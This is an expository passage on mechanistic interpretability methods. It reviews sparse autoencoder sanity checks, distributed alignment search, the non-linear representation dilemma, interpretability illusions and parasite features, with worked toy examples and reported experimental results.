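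In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Each SAE had the correct width and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four captured about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE found 43% of the true directions, while the other three found only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. This fits the order in which Peng and colleagues expect features to appear. Two SAEs can therefore have the same reconstruction score even when one has recovered about five times as many features as the other.

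One study compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on real activations from Gemma-2-2B with versions in which some part stayed at or near its random starting values. In the mildest version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. This version scored almost as well as a fully trained SAE, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for accuracy at detecting a concept with a single latent.

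These directions are less random than the name "frozen" suggests. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction leaves 36% of a direction's squared length for training to set. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, but the permitted movement can raise its cosine with that feature to about 0.6. If two runs started from different random directions and moved as far as allowed towards the same feature, their final directions would have a cosine of only about 0.36 with each other. Two such dictionaries could therefore do well on the standard tests and still fail the seed test almost completely.

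Korznikov and his co-authors observed that the directions of ordinary SAEs also stay close to their starting values, while the loss levels off early. If this is common, some of the disagreement between seeds is left over from their different starting values. This is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, because the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% even when Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens.

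Freezing parts completely did more damage. With random decoder directions, the captured variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, although single latents could still detect concepts about as well as before (0.70 in both cases, at one sparsity setting). The most demanding test was causal editing, in which researchers transfer latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. Trained SAEs scored between 0.72 and 0.74 at most settings, while SAEs with a frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62, and one with a frozen encoder scored 0.63. Korznikov and his co-authors take such results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs. That criticism needs some qualification for the completely frozen versions, because the score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an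 edit that did nothing would already score about 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the trained dictionaries did roughly twice as well as the random ones.

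## Why causal tests prove too much when any map is allowed

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that moving from probes to causal tests does not by itself solve the problem of choosing a probe, because causal tests involve a similar choice. A probe can read information that a network never uses, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Much of the field moved to causal tests because they seemed to avoid both problems. If a researcher changes part of an activation and the output changes exactly as a hypothesis predicts, the network evidently uses that part.

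### When a network counts as running an algorithm

Roughly, a simpler algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network when every intervention on the algorithm's variables has a counterpart in the network with a matching effect.

The usual test case is the hierarchical equality task, a general version of the face-matching problem described earlier. Given four items a, b, c and d, the answer is "yes" if both pairs, (a, b) and (c, d), match or if neither does. Psychologists use versions of this task to test abstract thinking in infants and other animals. One obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, $L$ (whether a equals b) and $R$ (whether c equals d), and then compares them.

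An *interchange intervention* gives a variable the value it has for a different input. Take a base input whose right pair doesn't match and a source input whose left pair doesn't match:

| | $L$: a equals b? | $R$: c equals d? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| base input | yes | no | no |
| source input | no | yes | no |
| base input with the source's $L$ | no | no | yes |

The algorithm outputs "no" for both inputs, but it should output "yes" for the base input when $L$ is replaced with its value from the source. If a network uses this algorithm, its output should also change from "no" to "yes" when researchers copy the part of the activation that holds $L$ from the source run into the base run.

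Geiger and colleagues build a network by hand in which that part is easy to find. Its inputs are zeros and ones, and the four neurons of its first hidden layer compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c).$$

The first two are both 0 if a equals b, and otherwise one of them is 1, so together they hold $L$. The other two hold $R$.

In earlier work, Atticus Geiger and other co-authors studied a network that had learned the task from examples. They found no grouping of its neurons that matched the algorithm, but after rotating a layer's activations they found coordinates that did. An *alignment map* $\varphi$ generalises that rotation. It is an invertible function that re-describes a layer's activations in new coordinates, and researchers can assign some of these to $L$ and others to $R$.

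### Distributed alignment search, step by step

The same earlier group introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which finds $\varphi$ by training. Sutter and colleagues apply it to hierarchical equality as follows.

1. Train a network on the task and freeze its weights. Theirs takes 16 numbers (four for each item), has three hidden layers of 16 neurons, and answers more than 99% of inputs correctly.
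2. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and the coordinates for each variable, for example the first eight for $L$ and the other eight for $R$.
3. Draw a base input and a source input, and use the algorithm to work out the right answer after the swap.
4. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer and apply $\varphi$ to both activations. Copy the source's $L$ coordinates into the base's list, apply $\varphi^{-1}$, and run the remaining layers.
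5. Adjust $\varphi$ by gradient descent so that the network gives the algorithm's answer a higher probability. Repeat this for 1.28 million interventions, a third of them on $L$, a third on $R$ and a third on both.
6. Test the finished map on 10,000 new interventions. The share of them after which the network gives the algorithm's answer is the *interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA). Guessing would score about 50%.

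In the original method $\varphi$ is an orthogonal matrix, and the swap takes a simple form. Let $P$ be the projection onto the subspace that the researcher has assigned to $L$. The new activation is then

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

This formula depends only on the subspace, so rotating the coordinates within it changes nothing. A successful search therefore identifies a subspace but not individual directions within it.

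Using orthogonal maps, Sutter and colleagues found, as in the earlier work, that IIA is much lower in the third layer than in the first. One might conclude that the network computes the two equalities early and has merged them by the third layer.

That conclusion depends on limiting how flexible $\varphi$ can be. Step 5 trains the map to make the network behave like the algorithm, and step 6 then counts this behaviour as evidence that the network implements the algorithm. The procedure does not separately check that the $L$ coordinates hold the value of $L$. A rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 adjustable numbers and must treat every activation the same way, so its success is informative, whereas a more flexible map could produce the agreement by itself.

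### A map for every algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\varphi$ can be any invertible function, then every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The interventions they consider only copy values that some input produces. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Text qualifies, because every text is a finite string from a finite vocabulary.
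- Every layer is injective, so two inputs never share an activation.
- Each possible answer is reachable from every layer: some activation there makes the remaining layers give it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

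These assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove injectivity for transformers with random weights, and the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues covers trained ones. The assumption about reachable answers can fail if a model's last layer has so few dimensions that some tokens can never score highest, but this seems to be rare in practice.

A simplified version of the proof shows where the trick lies. Number the inputs, and let $\varphi$ turn the activation for input $n$ into the code $(n, n, n)$, with one coordinate for $L$, one for $R$ and one to spare. Such a code exists because the activation determines the input. Each coordinate alone now determines everything about the input, including whether a equals b. (The real proof uses any code in which each coordinate identifies the activation. One always exists, because there are countably many activations to label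 and uncountably many real numbers to label them with.)

Copying $L$ from input 42 into input 17 gives the code $(42, 17, 17)$. No input has this code, so we can choose which activation $\varphi^{-1}$ returns for it. We look up $L$ for input 42 and $R$ for input 17, compare them, and choose an activation from which the remaining layers produce the resulting answer. At least one exists, by the assumption about reachable answers. Since the network is continuous, nearby activations give the same answer, so there are uncountably many and we never run out of unused ones. $\varphi^{-1}$ maps codes such as $(17, 17, 17)$ back to their own activations, and the network answers those inputs correctly because it solves the task.

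Every intervention now has the predicted effect, but we ran the algorithm ourselves when we chose the activation for $(42, 17, 17)$. The network only had to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer. The map computes the algorithm, much as we worried earlier that a powerful probe might compute the Othello board itself.

An orthogonal map doesn't offer this freedom. Once we have fixed the subspace, the formula above determines where every swap ends up.

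### What trained maps can do

The theorem establishes that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of three kinds. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best ones to swap. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix. The nonlinear map is a *reversible network*, which splits the activation into two halves, $u$ and $v$, and computes

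$$u' = u + F(v), \qquad v' = v + G(u'),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. Subtracting $G(u')$ from $v'$ recovers $v$, and subtracting $F(v)$ from $u'$ recovers $u$, so the map is invertible however complicated $F$ and $G$ are. More or wider layers make it more powerful.

On the hierarchical equality task, using ten-layer reversible networks as maps brought IIA close to 100% in all three layers of the trained network. This removed the difference between early and late layers that had seemed to show where the network holds $L$ and $R$. The most powerful maps also reached over 80% on networks with random weights, in the best of five runs.

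The results were more striking on *indirect object identification*, a test for language models. A sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records in one intermediate variable whether the first or second person is the giver, then names the other. Sutter and colleagues looked for this algorithm in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached near-perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models never learn the task, even with full training.

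The theorem doesn't strictly cover these cases, because it assumes a network that solves the task. But the proof uses that assumption only for unaltered inputs, and the reported IIA counts only interventions, which is presumably why IIA can be high on a network that fails the task.

Another experiment is more damaging to unrestricted maps, because the right answer is known. Write $p$, $q$ and $r$ for whether each of three pairs of items matches. The task is to compute ($p$ and $q$) or ($q$ and $r$), which is logically the same as $q$ and ($p$ or $r$). Algorithm A stores "$p$ and $q$" and "$q$ and $r$" and then combines them with "or". Algorithm B stores "$q$" and "$p$ or $r$" and combines them with "and". Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use A and others to use B, and then tested each for both. These are the approximate results for the layer in which the training placed the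 variables:

| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 100% | near 100% |
| A | B | 75% | near 100% |
| B | B | 100% | 100% |
| B | A | 65% | 100% |

Linear maps identified the algorithm that each network had learned, while nonlinear maps fitted either algorithm. This is only limited support for linear maps, because training had forced these networks to store the variables in particular neurons, where a linear map was bound to find them. We can't tell from this experiment whether networks trained without that constraint also encode their variables linearly.

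### Where flexible maps struggled

The exception was an algorithm that copies the first item, a, into an intermediate variable and computes everything else in the final step. The theorem implies that some map should align it perfectly, but its IIA on hierarchical equality stayed near 50% for every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues traced the failure to the capacity of the reversible network. When they trained the network on all 1.28 million interventions, IIA didn't exceed 55% even on the training data. When they used only 1,000, IIA on those interventions exceeded 99%, which suggests memorisation.

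The trained network does preserve $a$, since no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activation. But it keeps inputs with the same $L$ and $R$ very close together. In the third layer, the closest pair with the same $L$ and $R$ was about 0.0003 apart, while the closest pair that differed in $L$ or $R$ was about 0.015 apart. In the raw inputs, the two distances differed only by a factor of about two. The results from a flexible map of limited size therefore still depend on what the network has made easy to read.

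Training also reduces how complex the map needs to be. The largest Pythia model begins to learn the sentence task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible network aligned the model almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. So even if the existence of a map is uninformative, we can learn something about the network from the complexity of the simplest map that works.

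The alignments with random models were also hard to find. For the two smallest models, Sutter and colleagues had to use double-precision arithmetic, and IIA stayed low for a long time before it suddenly jumped. Most of the five training runs of the largest model gave similar results, but for one they found no good map, probably because they hadn't tuned the training enough.

The most important exception came when Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new names. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new, but their names could also appear in the training sentences. With separate sets of names, the nonlinear map failed on the random model but still reached perfect IIA on the trained one, where the linear map also did reasonably well. The map for the random model had evidently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read who gives what to whom.

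### Restrict the maps or accept every algorithm

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, and they have no general argument that networks must encode everything linearly. But if they allow all maps, a successful alignment is no evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

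Nor can they simply use the method to find out which maps are right. Someone who wants to know whether a network encodes $L$ linearly may run DAS with a linear map, but the choice of map already assumes an answer. Comparing maps helps a little. Because the linear map's success rose along with the Pythia model's accuracy, Sutter and colleagues feel inclined to favour linear encoding there, but they admit that they can't turn this intuition into an argument. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task. (At that model's width of 1,024, an orthogonal matrix has more than half a million adjustable numbers, compared with 120 in the small network.)

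They recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow. A researcher with reason to expect linear encoding should use linear maps, and anyone else has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. Probing researchers also came to weigh accuracy against complexity, but they did not agree on how much added accuracy justifies a more complex probe.

Another response is to require each rule of the algorithm, and not just the effect of each intervention, to correspond to some part of the network. Lorenz and Tull (2026) define this stricter relation in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, but they leave open how often typical examples meet it.

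### Prediction as the test of a map

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep the definition. They say a network implements an algorithm only *relative to a class of translations*, their term for one-to-one re-descriptions such as alignment maps. If only rotations are allowed, a network may implement one algorithm and not another, but if all translations are allowed, it implements every algorithm that meets the theorem's conditions. They think even this weakest sense of implementation is useful, because we can control the network by using the translation to convert any change to the algorithm's variables into a change to the network with the corresponding effect. The changes are also modular, so we can alter $L$ without altering $R$.

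They illustrate how odd such control can be with a circuit that computes the final answer $Y$ from all four items in one step and stores $L$ and $Y$, but not $R$. Since $Y$ is "yes" exactly when $L$ equals $R$, we can recover $R$ by checking whether $L$ equals $Y$, so the pairs $(L, Y)$ and $(L, R)$ carry the same information. To set $L$ to "no" and leave $R$ as it is, we have to overwrite $L$ in the circuit and also replace the rule for $Y$ with "c differs from d". The algorithm is supposed to contribute a separate comparison of c with d, but that comparison enters the circuit only through our intervention.

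Geiger and colleagues say that this circuit implements the algorithm, relative to a class of translations that includes this one. They think many people would deny this because of a sense that the algorithm explains the circuit badly. For them, a good explanation has to cover more than the behaviour already observed, because researchers see only a sample of what a system does, want to know how it will change with further training, and study tasks that rarely have sharp limits. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage with shapes and arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, we'd conclude that the algorithm we attributed to her was too general. A contrived map doesn't support such predictions about new cases.

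They are also reassured by how hard the contrived maps are to find, and write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true of the algorithm that copies a, but not of the random Pythia models or the networks trained on algorithm A or B, where reversible networks learned maps that worked almost perfectly on held-out interventions.

Better support comes from the experiment with new names, in which the nonlinear map still worked on the trained model but failed on the random one. Geiger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others, which used only linear maps to locate variables inside language models. Knowing where these variables were helped predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task, including cases where other prediction methods failed. For instance, a model that can judge whether a price in dollars lies between two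 limits may fail when the price is in Turkish lira. Roughly, the models succeeded when they handled the new input with the algorithm they already used. Because the study didn't use nonlinear maps, it shows that linear maps can be useful for prediction but not that nonlinear ones would do worse.

### What the reply leaves relative

Prediction can't separate good maps from contrived ones if the question is only which maps exist, because the map in the theorem works for every input on the list, including untried ones. In the example with numbered inputs, $(42, 17, 17)$ leads to the right answer even if no researcher ever looks at input 42. Prediction is a useful test only for maps that researchers fit on some inputs and then try on others. The result then depends on the size of the reversible network, the amount of data and the training procedure. These choices favour some maps over others,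 so they restrict the map even when nobody states a restriction.

Whether a map passes a causal test also depends on which new inputs are used. In the experiment with algorithms A and B, nonlinear maps for the wrong algorithm passed on fresh inputs of the same kind as the training data. On the random Pythia model, the map passed on new sentences but failed on new names. The new inputs have to differ from the training data in some respect that matters, and which respects matter depends on what the researcher wants to predict. Geiger and colleagues similarly tie claims about implementation to our explanatory aims, and they expect the right restrictions to differ between kinds of system and task.

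So under this reply, findings depend on the range of cases an explanation should cover rather than on the class of maps, and I think that is an improvement.

Choosing the class of maps can settle in advance whether an alignment will succeed, whereas testing the alignment on new names or a new currency leaves the result open, and someone who prefers a different algorithm can run the same test. More than one candidate may pass such a test. On the trained Pythia model, both the linear and the nonlinear map carried over to new names, and the nonlinear one scored higher, so prediction gave no reason to insist on linear maps there. A sharper test would use a network trained to use algorithm A, fit nonlinear maps for both A and B on one range of inputs, and compare them on a different kind of input. If the map for B failed and the map for A held up, prediction would have identified the algorithm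 without requiring maps to be linear.

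## Rival explanations that pass the same causal test

Unrestricted maps can fit every algorithm to every network that solves a task. Allowing only rotations, or at most linear maps, does not generally narrow the candidates to one explanation per network, because several usually pass the test even under a stricter rule that forbids any change of coordinates and requires each variable of the algorithm to sit in particular neurons.

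### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check almost every candidate explanation. Their first example is a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. It has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched for explanations in two ways.

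One search began by locating the parts of the network that could do the computation. It tested every *circuit*, a part of the network that connects inputs to output, by running it without the rest of the network. 85 circuits made no mistakes. The next step was to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", whose values fitted the neuron's activations. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent labellings on average, or about 45,500 across all 85.

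The other search started with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates, and tried every assignment of their intermediate gates to groups of neurons. Across the two algorithms, 159 assignments had perfect IIA, and each algorithm had more than one. So the causal test didn't single out one algorithm or one location for it in the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one assignment that passed, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits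 that reproduced those layers' output.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count separately even if they differ only by a connection that has no effect on the answers. The gate labels had to fit the neurons' activations but did not have to pass any interchange interventions. The count of 159 is also unusually high. One set of small networks averaged 2.7 algorithms and about 10 assignments. Even so, an average of 2.7 is too many to report one algorithm as the only explanation.

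### When two explanations conflict

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Some pairs that meet this definition still make the same predictions about the network. In another XOR network, the researchers tested 56 logical formulas for XOR and found four that fit. One is "not both, and at least one", where one neuron holds "not both" and a second holds "at least one". Another is "not (both or neither)", where the first neuron holds "both" and the second holds "neither". Each neuron's value is 1 under one formula whenever it is 0 under the other, so the two formulas predict the same output after any swap. The remaining two formulas form a similar pair.

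It is harmless to have several explanations that differ in this way. Méloux and his co-authors give an example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics treat different quantities as basic but make the same predictions.

Two explanations conflict when they predict different behaviour for some input or intervention. One neuron in the same XOR network has its highest activation when both inputs are 0, a lower one when one input is 1, and its lowest when both are. If we count activations above $-0.003$ as 1, the neuron computes "not both". If we count only those above $0.321$ as 1, it computes "neither". Both labels fit its activations, but they make different predictions if we run the network on an input with a single 1 and replace the neuron's value with the one it has when both inputs are 0. Under the first label, the variable stays at 1, so the answer should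 not change. Under the second, it goes from 0 to 1, so the answer may well change. We could therefore use an interchange intervention to decide between the labels, which we can't do from ordinary runs.

Two explanations can both have perfect IIA and still conflict, because IIA covers only the swaps that each explanation specifies and, in practice, only the inputs that researchers try. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who want an explanation only for prediction and control may not need a unique one. That is reasonable when having several explanations does no harm, but otherwise one of them will give a wrong prediction somewhere, and researchers can't tell where from its IIA score.

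### Swaps that work through a dormant direction

Rotating the basis makes it possible to pass the causal test in a way that doesn't seem to involve the network's usual computation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a toy network that copies a number $x$ from input to output. Its three hidden neurons hold $x$, $0$ and $x$, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron is *causally disconnected* because it has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant* because it could change the output but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

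Now swap only the component of the activation along the direction $(1,1,0)$, which combines the disconnected neuron with the dormant one. For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the difference between the activations is $(4,0,4)$. Its component along $(1,1,0)$ is $(2,2,0)$, and we add that to the base:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base input, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
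| source input, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| base after the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output is exactly what it should be if the direction stored $x$, but the swap did not change the neuron that normally carries $x$. Instead, it took the difference between the two inputs' activations in a neuron that has no effect on the output, and wrote half of that difference into a neuron that is normally inactive.

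Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion* and think it is common in the feed-forward layers of transformers. Such a layer has many more neurons than the residual stream has coordinates, so the matrix that writes its results to the stream maps a large set of directions to zero. They used distributed alignment search in GPT-2 on indirect object identification, the task with two names, and found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the order of the names. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They found something similar for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

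They don't conclude that such swaps are useless. In the same task with names, they also found a direction whose role they confirmed with further experiments, and they think the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

### Why a dormant direction need not be a fault

Several developers of distributed alignment search objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a good description of a variable will often include some of those directions.

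They support this with the test that Makelov and colleagues used for illusions, which removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect later layers and checks whether the swap still works. In the toy network, everyone agrees that $(0,0,1)$, the direction of the third neuron, is correct. But the output weights are $(0,2,1)$, so moving along $(0,-1,2)$ doesn't change the output, and $(0,0,1)$ lies partly along that direction. Removing this part leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$. A swap along what remains, without rescaling it, moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. This is a fifth of the agreed direction's original effect, so it would fail the test and be classed as an illusion.

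Wu and colleagues also describe the toy network as one that copies its input in two ways, like the sum $x - x + x$. Changing the basis makes this visible. Call the three neurons $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$, and let $p = n_1 + n_2$ and $q = n_1 - n_2$. Since $2n_2 = p - q$, the output is

$$2n_2 + n_3 = p - q + n_3.$$

On ordinary inputs, $p$, $q$ and $n_3$ all equal $x$. Replacing $p$ with its value for another input $x'$ gives $x' - x + x = x'$, and so does replacing $n_3$. In this basis no direction is dormant, and two active directions cancel each other.

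The difference between the two descriptions of the toy network is harmless, because they express the same linear function in different coordinates and predict the same output for every intervention. The network has no ReLU, so nothing in it makes the neurons a special basis. Makelov and colleagues also noticed the second description, but their doubts are about real models. By their reasoning, nearly every feed-forward layer between two components that communicate a feature would contain a cancelling pair for that feature, which they find implausible.

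Their experiments were also weaker evidence than the toy example suggests. In the feed-forward layers, the single directions they found for the order of the names had an IIA between 0.0% and 4.2%, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They relied instead on the average change in the gap between the two names' scores. On this evidence, the illusion could change that gap but would rarely change the model's answer. Wu and colleagues regard an IIA of 4% as finding nothing, and cite values of about 85% from their own study of the language model Alpaca.

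### Joining two unrelated directions

Later work found misleading directions that do change answers. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on the theorem about unrestricted maps, allow only linear maps. They look for two directions in a layer. A *discriminative direction* separates the activations for two kinds of input, such as sentences about men and sentences about women. Pushing the activation far enough one way along a *steering direction* produces one output, and pushing it far enough the other way produces another. If the two directions are causally unrelated but a map combines them into a single variable, the result is a *parasite feature*.

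The model may use the steering direction all the time, unlike the dormant direction in the toy network. The discriminative direction may also store information that the model uses for other tasks, so it need not be disconnected.

Their introductory example is a language model that makes verbs agree with subjects in number. Adding a neuron that stores the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections leaves the model's output unchanged on every input, so gender can't control the verb. But an alignment map can join the new neuron to the direction for number.

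To see how, describe each activation by two coordinates, gender and number. Let gender be $-2$ for a man and $+2$ for a woman. Let the verb be singular when number is negative and plural when it is positive. All the subjects are singular, with number at $-1$. The base sentence is about a man, at $(-2,-1)$, and the source sentence is about a woman, at $(2,-1)$. They differ by $(4,0)$. Swapping the component along the diagonal $(1,1)$ adds half of that difference to each coordinate:

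$$(-2,-1) + (2,2) = (0,1).$$

Number has gone from $-1$ to $+1$, and the model now ranks "are" above "is", although the two sentences differ only in gender. The reverse swap, putting a man into a sentence about a woman, gives $(2,-1) + (-2,-2) = (0,-3)$, and the verb stays singular. Anyone who looked only at these swaps would conclude that the model uses plural verbs for women.

### What a little stretching adds

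The diagonal is a rotation of the original axes, so allowing only rotations does not prevent the problem. But a rotation can make the verb plural only if the difference in gender is large enough. If the new axis makes an angle $\theta$ with the gender axis, the swap changes number by the difference in gender times $\cos\theta\sin\theta$, and $\cos\theta\sin\theta$ is never more than a half. If gender were stored at $-0.5$ and $+0.5$, a rotation could move number at most from $-1$ to $-0.5$, and the verb would remain singular.

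A general linear map doesn't have this limit, because it can read along one direction and write along another. With such a map, swapping one coordinate gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big[r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big]\,w,$$

where the only constraint on the reading direction $r$ and the writing direction $w$ is that $r \cdot w = 1$. For a rotation they have to be the same unit vector. Here we can choose $r = (1,0)$ and $w = (1,2)$, which read gender and add twice the difference to number. The small gap of 1 then moves number from $-1$ to $+1$.

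The same stretching magnifies differences between subjects of the same gender. If two men differed by 0.6 along the gender axis, swapping one for the other could move number by 1.2 and wrongly make the verb plural. Sutter and colleagues therefore require the two groups to be far enough apart relative to the spread within each. They state that, under this condition, some invertible linear map aligns the network with an algorithm that links the two directions, whether or not the network itself links them. They give a similar theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions.

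Both theorems seem to need the further assumption that the algorithm matches the network's ordinary behaviour. For two inputs of the same kind, the proofs show only that a swap leaves the output unchanged, which is correct only if the output already agreed with the algorithm. In the gender example, swapping a woman into a sentence about the same woman changes nothing, so the model still outputs "is", while the algorithm gives "are". The gender rule is easy to reject because it predicts sentences that the model doesn't produce.

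### Gender, carrying and sentiment in real models

Sutter and colleagues' experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation and then applies a small linear map to two of the coordinates. They first looked for the gender rule in Pythia-1B, with 400 training pairs and 50 test pairs in which every subject was singular. For pairs of the same gender, the training target was no change. Rotations had some effect on the verb, and the more flexible maps had a strong effect in many layers.

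They repeated the search in two other models and scored the maps by how far a swap shifts the log odds towards the intended verb, so a score of 3.6 means the odds change by a factor of about 37. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation scored 2.03 and the best flexible map 2.83. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did slightly better, with 2.53 against 2.46. The researchers don't settle why, but rotations may have been finding the parasite there too.

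No researcher would propose the gender rule, so it does little harm. Their second case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. To add two-digit numbers, a model might store whether the ones digits add up to more than 9 and, if so, add 1 to the tens digit. A benchmark for interpretability methods had listed this "carry" variable as one a model could reasonably have. There is a carry in $27 + 64 = 91$ but not in $18 + 11 = 29$, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should give 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but searches using rotations had failed to find the variable in it. With the more flexible maps, trained on 34,400 pairs of sums, the researchers seemed to find it.

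They then made three further checks.

- They moved the activation to many points in the map's two-dimensional plane and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, while the answer changed by ten along the other. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.
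- They trained maps to make the carry variable change the answer by $n$ instead of 10, for every $n$ from 1 to 9. No theory of addition predicts such a variable, but each of these maps worked at least 96.6% of the time.
- They deleted the plane from the activation altogether. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting a random plane.

The two explanations predict different behaviour in the last check. Nearly half of all pairs of ones digits produce a carry, so if the model relied on this plane to know when to carry, deleting it should have caused many more errors. Sutter and colleagues caution that other parts of a model can compensate for a deletion, and they leave open that the model stores a real carry variable in some non-linear form. The check with other values of $n$ shows that the map would have succeeded whether or not the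 model stores a carry variable, so its success is not evidence for one.

Another experiment shows that a parasite feature can pass a test on new kinds of input. Llama read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and judged whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to make this judgement depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment, then tested it with nouns and adjectives that never appeared in training. Swaps between the two topics still made the intended judgement about 37 times more probable relative to the other one. Testing on new names had shown that the map for the untrained Pythia model depended on particular words. The parasite feature can pass this kind of test because the model itself groups new food words with old ones and already has a general direction for sentiment. A better test would change something for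 which the proposed explanation and the parasite predict different results, as the deletion does for addition.

### When the answer becomes unique again

Researchers can restrict maps further by starting from known groups of coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) assumes that each concept occupies its own *block* of one or more coordinates, and that researchers intervene only on whole blocks. It finds that a re-description of the activations can change each block in any invertible way, even a non-linear one, and move coordinates to new positions without breaking any explanation built on those blocks, provided that researchers keep track of which concept goes with which block. Any other re-description breaks at least one such explanation, though it may leave others intact.

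To show what goes wrong, they replace two binary variables $(x_1, x_2)$ with $(x_1 \oplus x_2,\ x_2)$, where $\oplus$ is XOR. Setting $x_1$ to 0 is a simple intervention in the old coordinates. In the new ones, it means copying the second coordinate into the first, and recovering $x_1$ takes both coordinates. Switching from "mine" to colour in the idealised Othello network has the same structure, because setting a disc to "mine" means giving it the colour of whichever player is about to move.

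The result also explains what is wrong with the diagonal in the gender example. If gender and number are separate blocks, a 45-degree rotation mixes them, and neither new coordinate determines gender or number alone, so swapping one of them is not an intervention on either concept. But this reasoning assumes the blocks are already known, and the theorem doesn't say how to find them. Other work proves that certain methods recover blocks under strong assumptions, for example that each block contributes separately to the data and that the contributions add up.

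In a small experiment, Zaghw and colleagues trained eleven autoencoders on artificial data with that additive structure. One served as the reference, and only four of the other ten reconstructed the data well enough to keep. Edits of whole blocks carried over from the reference to all four with a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with just under 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. So when the blocks are right, an intervention can mean the same thing in independently trained models even if their coordinates inside a block differ.

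Another approach is to test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying a single algorithm for either. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this rule, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)" should count as the same interpretation of an XOR network, since they differ only in which values are labeled 0 and 1.

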